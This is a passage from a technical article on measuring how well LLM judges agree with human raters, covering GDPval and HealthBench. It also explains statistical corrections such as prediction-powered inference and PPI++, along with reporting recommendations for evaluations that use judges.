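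Patwardhan and colleagues consider the usual chance-corrected statistics less suitable for their data because the scores are ordered. This objection is weak because weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered scores.

The study reports other limits. The grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, and the agreement figures exclude those tasks.

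In an outside run, Inspect Evals submitted work by GPT-5 at low effort to OpenAI's grading service and got an average score of 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. With half credit for ties, the leaderboard figures come to about 33%. The 14-point gap gives some idea of how generous the automated grader may have been to GPT-5, but it does not measure the grader's bias, because the outside run also used different tools and produced new work.

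Recruiting new experts would be expensive because each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts each grading 100 pairs would need over 200 hours in total. They would also need the professionals' finished work, which the study does not list among its released materials. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead graded GDPval with Gemini 3 Pro and a rubric, without the professionals' work, and calls the result "at best a proxy" for expert preferences.

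OpenAI gives cost as its reason for offering an automated grader. It removed details that could identify the professionals who wrote the tasks. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the grader as less reliable than experts, and OpenAI does not use it to replace them. The missing votes therefore matter less for OpenAI's own results, which rest on expert grading, than for outsiders who rely on the grader. OpenAI scheduled its general Evals platform to close on 30 November 2026. The notice does not mention the GDPval grader, so anyone planning to use it should first check that it still accepts work.

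### HealthBench

HealthBench grades medical answers against written criteria, and its released labels record whether physicians thought an answer met each one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) quotes OpenAI's macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's conclusion that the model agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. The physicians passed 77% of the answers, so a grader that passed everything would have a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

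Other researchers have used the file to test that conclusion with a new judge, Gemma-4-31B. In *MeditronFO*, it scored 0.698 (interval 0.692 to 0.705), against 0.672 for physicians. These scores convert to a Scott's pi of about 0.40 for Gemma and 0.34 for the physicians, and OpenAI's figure for GPT-4.1 converts to 0.42. The judges match physicians as well as other physicians do, but the physicians agree only modestly with each other.

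Outsiders can also use the labels to investigate why physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer cases might therefore raise agreement more than stricter selection of physicians would, although these two problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

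Even in this release, the labels cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many cases, not the benchmark's other criteria, which were written for single conversations. Gemma and GPT-4.1 agree with physicians about equally well on the labelled criteria, but their scores are not interchangeable. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than in OpenAI's published results, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored 11.6 points higher on the hardest cases and 6.4 points lower on the part that uses only the general criteria.

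### Access for a trusted third party

A company that will not publish its labels could give them, along with the items and the judge's verdicts, to an independent organisation under a confidentiality agreement. The organisation could recompute the agreement, publish the confusion matrix and the human baseline, and relabel a random sample it chose itself. For GDPval, it could calculate weighted kappa for each model without releasing anyone's work. For Bloom, it could count how often Opus and people disagreed about whether a transcript scored at least 7.

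The company could also run a retired judge on new items for the organisation. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, so this should be technically possible for Opus 4.1. Anthropic already offers API access to the retired Claude Opus 3 on request, but has not promised such access for every model.

Readers would still have to trust the organisation, so the terms of its access should require it to choose its analyses before seeing the labels and leave it free to publish an unfavourable result. If the company can veto publication, outsiders will see only the checks that the judge passed.

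## Using judge scores once agreement has been measured

A judge can agree well with a reliable panel of human raters and still rank two models in the wrong order. An agreement figure averages the judge's errors over every model it graded, so it does not show whether the judge is more lenient towards one of them.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and people would pass 60% of each model's answers. The judge accepts 90% of the good answers from both models, but it also accepts 20% of model A's bad answers and 35% of model B's, perhaps because B sounds more confident.

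| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers the judge accepts | 540 | 540 |
| Good answers it rejects | 60 | 60 |
| Bad answers it accepts | 80 | 140 |
| Bad answers it rejects | 320 | 260 |
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's pass rate | 62% | 68% |

Over all 2,000 answers, the judge agrees with people 83% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.64. Yet it falsely puts B six points ahead, and an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.005. Grading 10,000 answers from each model would only make this result look more certain.

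An ordinary validation study would probably miss the problem. With 100 human labels per model, the judge would wrongly accept about 8 of A's 40 bad answers and 14 of B's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 340 labels per model.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that high agreement only weakly limits this kind of bias. With 90% agreement on each model, a judge's scores can be off by up to 10 points in either direction, so the judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 20 points apart. For models about 2 points apart, it would need 99% agreement on both.

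This especially affects strong models. When an older model supplies the answer key for a multiple-choice exam, the key marks a better model wrong on every question that only the better model gets right. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of MMLU exam questions correctly, but using its answers as the key ranked the top ten models far from their correct order.

### How often raw scores give a false result

Arawjo simulated studies that compared groups of items with no true difference in quality. The simulated judges favoured some groups over others by varying amounts and made random errors. Tests on the judges' raw scores should have found a difference 5% of the time.

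On five-point scales, the false-positive rate was highest when quadratic-weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was about 0.80 to 0.90, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose steadily as the correlation with human scores increased. For yes-or-no labels, a higher Cohen's kappa lowered the rate, but it could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

Better agreement can make false differences between groups more likely, because a fixed bias is easier to detect when there is less noise around it. For example, a judge might score one of two groups of 500 essays 0.2 standard deviations too high, even though both groups have the same true quality. If the judge's random errors vary as much as the true scores do, its correlation with people is about 0.71, and a test finds a false difference about 61% of the time. If the errors are only 0.3 times as large, the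 correlation rises to about 0.95 and the false-positive rate to 86%.

These rates depend on the assumed bias. When Arawjo's simulated judges favoured neither group, the false-positive rate stayed at about 5% at every level of agreement. The 37% rate comes from judges with a strong bias. The simulations therefore show that a judge can agree well with human raters and still produce a false finding, but they do not estimate how many published findings are false.

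Arawjo also found a real case, using 860 essays by students learning English on four topics. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between the topics (p = 0.47), but the average score of six LLM judges did (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges overrated essays about being busy and slightly underrated those about distance learning. In a validation sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' weighted kappa with the raters was 0.66, high enough that many researchers would use the scores. Arawjo chose these topics because the human scores were nearly equal, and several of the judges were small models, so the case shows that the problem can occur with real judges but not that it is common.

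### Correcting the scores with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's error and remove it from the result. It works as follows:

1. Run the judge on every item.
2. Draw a random sample of the items, and have people label it.
3. On that sample, subtract the judge's average score from the human average.
4. Add the difference to the judge's average on the remaining items.

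In a typical sample of 100 answers from model B, the judge would pass about 68 and people would pass 60, so the correction is −8 points. Adding this to the judge's 68% on the other 900 answers gives 60%. For model A, the correction is −2 points, and the result is also 60%.

The uncertainty has two parts:

variance = variance of judge's scores / m + variance of (human − judge) / n

Here m is the number of items that only the judge graded, and n is the number that people also labelled. Running the judge on more items shrinks the first part, but shrinking the second requires more human labels.

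If the judge is poor, this correction can be noisier than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids that by giving the judge a weight, w:

corrected average = human average + w × (judge's average on the other items − judge's average on the labelled items)

Setting w = 1 gives the basic method, and setting w = 0 uses only the human labels. PPI++ estimates the best weight from the data, so with enough labels its estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

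In the example, with 100 human labels for each model, the corrected difference is about zero, plus or minus 11 points. With the human labels alone, the margin would be 14 points. The raw judge scores put B ahead by 2 to 10 points, but that range is narrower only because it does not account for the judge's bias.

On the student essays, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the test with 300 different random samples of 30 essays per topic and found a significant difference in 5% of them. A test on the raw scores would have found one every time, because the raw scores were the same in every repetition.

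Correcting judge scores can also recover a real difference that the judge's bias has hidden. In a constructed example, Arawjo gave one version of a writing tool a true advantage of 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favoured the longer text of the other version. The raw scores showed no difference, although the judge's intraclass correlation with the human labels was 0.83. With 15 labels for each version, the corrected estimate of the advantage was 1.43 points.

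The labelled items have to be a random sample of each model's outputs. If all the models answered the same questions, people should label every model's answer to each sampled question. The team must not have used these items to tune the judge. Any systematic error in the human labels will remain in the corrected result. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per model and treats 15 as the minimum. If the judge makes no mistakes on a small sample, the method will treat it as perfect, so Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per model, with one small error in each direction.

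### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

For yes-or-no labels there is a simpler correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

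Sensitivity is the share of good answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. The corrected pass rate for model A is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60. For model B, it is (0.68 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.65 − 1), which is also 0.60.

A team can measure the two rates once and reuse them for new models only if the rates are the same for every model. If the team pooled the labels for A and B, it would get a specificity of 0.725 and corrected pass rates of about 55% and 65%. The correction would widen the false gap from 6 points to almost 10.

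In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Youden's J, the denominator of the formula above, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

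| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Simple correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Simple correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

No correction makes scores from a judge this poor trustworthy. Only PPI++ identified the better model, and its interval still missed the true lead of 4.8 points.

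Comparing Youden's J gave a clear warning in biology, but this check can miss a problem. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet sharing the error rates still produced a false lead of 8.9 points for Qwen. PPI++ estimated the gap at 0.9 points, with an interval that included the true gap.

Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can fail when the labelled items have a different share of good answers from the rest. Suppose the labels for model A came from an easier set on which 80% of its answers are good. The judge would pass 76% of the answers in that set, so prediction-powered inference would add 4 points to the judge's 62% on the real questions and give 66% instead of 60%. The simple correction would still give 60%, provided the judge's error rates were the same on both sets.

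Each method therefore depends on an assumption that can fail. Labelling a fresh random sample of each model's outputs largely avoids both problems, because the labelled items then resemble the rest and the judge's error rates are measured on that model's own outputs. If a team can only use older labels but knows that the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the short and long answers separately and then averaging the results. They also extend the method to more than two labels by replacing sensitivity and specificity with a full confusion matrix.

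### How much human labelling a judge can save

The benefit of a judge can be expressed as the number of human labels that would give the same precision without it:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. For model A, ρ² is about 0.5, so 100 human labels among 1,000 items are equivalent to 100 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 182 labels. For model B, ρ² is about 0.33, so they are equivalent to about 143. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, model A's 100 labels would be equivalent to at most about 200.

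The relevant correlation depends on the question. When two models answer the same items, it is the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human ones. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which made each label worth about 1.5 in simulations. Below 0.2 the gain was too small to justify using a judge. (For yes-or-no labels, these values correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.43.)

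Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives the same relationship by treating the items that people did not label as missing data, and uses it to plan how many human ratings a study needs. Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings, and ρ² is 0.70. It can reach that precision with 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings, or with 100 human ratings and 400 judge ratings. However many judge ratings it uses, it can never need fewer than 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 human ratings.

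These plans are sensitive to the value of ρ², which usually comes from a small pilot. If ρ² turned out to be 0.50 instead of 0.70, the 65 ratings would be worth about 126 instead of 200. A value near the bottom of the pilot's confidence interval is a sensible choice for planning.

Kim also suggests having people rate more of the items that the judge grades less accurately. In an example with 500 items at a ρ² of 0.8 and 500 at 0.3, the best plan takes 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the plan reduces the number of ratings only slightly unless the judge's accuracy varies a lot between groups.

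In other studies, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed by much less, or not at all. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers on each of two difficult multiple-choice exams. They then compared using human labels to correct the judge with using them to check a random sample of answers directly. Correcting the judge needed fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none of the 56 on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

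A judge with high agreement did not always reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but a label used to correct its scores was only a quarter as useful as one used to check an answer directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

The choice of correction explains part of this result. Choi and colleagues used the simple correction, which uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the pass rate. In the two-model example, with unlimited judge verdicts, 100 labels are worth only about 100 for model A and 50 for model B under the simple correction, compared with about 200 and 150 under PPI++. The study is therefore strong evidence against using the simple correction to save labels with such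 judges, but weaker evidence against using judges at all.

Lee and colleagues also compared the simple correction with using human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena votes, none of seven judges gave a more precise result than the same number of human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise result. A judge that recognises good and bad answers equally well has to be right about 85% of the time on each before this correction can reduce the number of human labels needed.

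A team can sometimes save labels without using a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because it used up labels on very small groups.

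### Judges no better than the model they grade

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings for right-or-wrong labels. If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. In that case, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

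The theorem covers judges that agree with human raters no more often than a judge that passed every answer, since that judge would be correct exactly as often as the model. A judge covered by the theorem can still be useful. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge catches all ten errors but also rejects ten good answers, the judge is right 90% of the time, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge.

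Kim's example, in which 65 ratings were as useful as 200, does not contradict this, because Kim's formula assumes a value for ρ², while the theorem rules out a ρ² of 0.70 in some cases. A judge that is clearly more accurate than the model can exceed the limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to four.

This is most likely when grading is much easier than the task, such as when the judge has a correct reference answer, or when a strong judge grades a weak model. In tests by Dorner and colleagues, the savings from yes-or-no verdicts exceeded the limit of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's estimated probability that an answer was right increased the savings, but not beyond two for a model stronger than the judge. The theorem also does not cover human ratings on a scale.

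Judges save the least human work on the newest and strongest models, where expert labels are likely to cost the most. A team that tests a new model with an older judge should budget for at least half the labels it would need without the judge.

### What to report and publish

Arawjo and Fiedler both offer checklists for papers that use judges. So does *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which asks authors to state whether the judge graded the outputs of other models, annotated other text, or did both. Combined with the checks in earlier sections, they suggest that a paper should report:

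- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings
- who the raters were, how well they agreed before any discussion, and how the researchers pooled their labels
- how the researchers chose the items for people to label, how many they chose from each model, and whether they had used any of them to tune the judge
- the four counts of human and judge verdicts for each model separately, with intervals for sensitivity and specificity
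- for a comparison of two models, the difference in Youden's J and its interval
- the raw and corrected results side by side, with the name of the correction and whether models shared error rates
- the value of ρ² and the effective number of labels
- what each confidence interval covers, such as the choice of items, the human labels or repeated runs of the judge

If the judge's error rates clearly differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable answer. Naming the correction before collecting the human labels removes that temptation.

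The item-by-item file described earlier, which gives each rater's label and identifies raters by code, is still the most useful thing to publish. To let readers check a correction, it should also include the answers that only the judge graded, the model that wrote each answer, and each answer's chance of being chosen for human labelling. For the two models in the example, the file would have 2,000 rows, 200 of them with human labels. A reader could use it to find that the judge accepted more of B's bad answers, apply a different correction, or add new labels.
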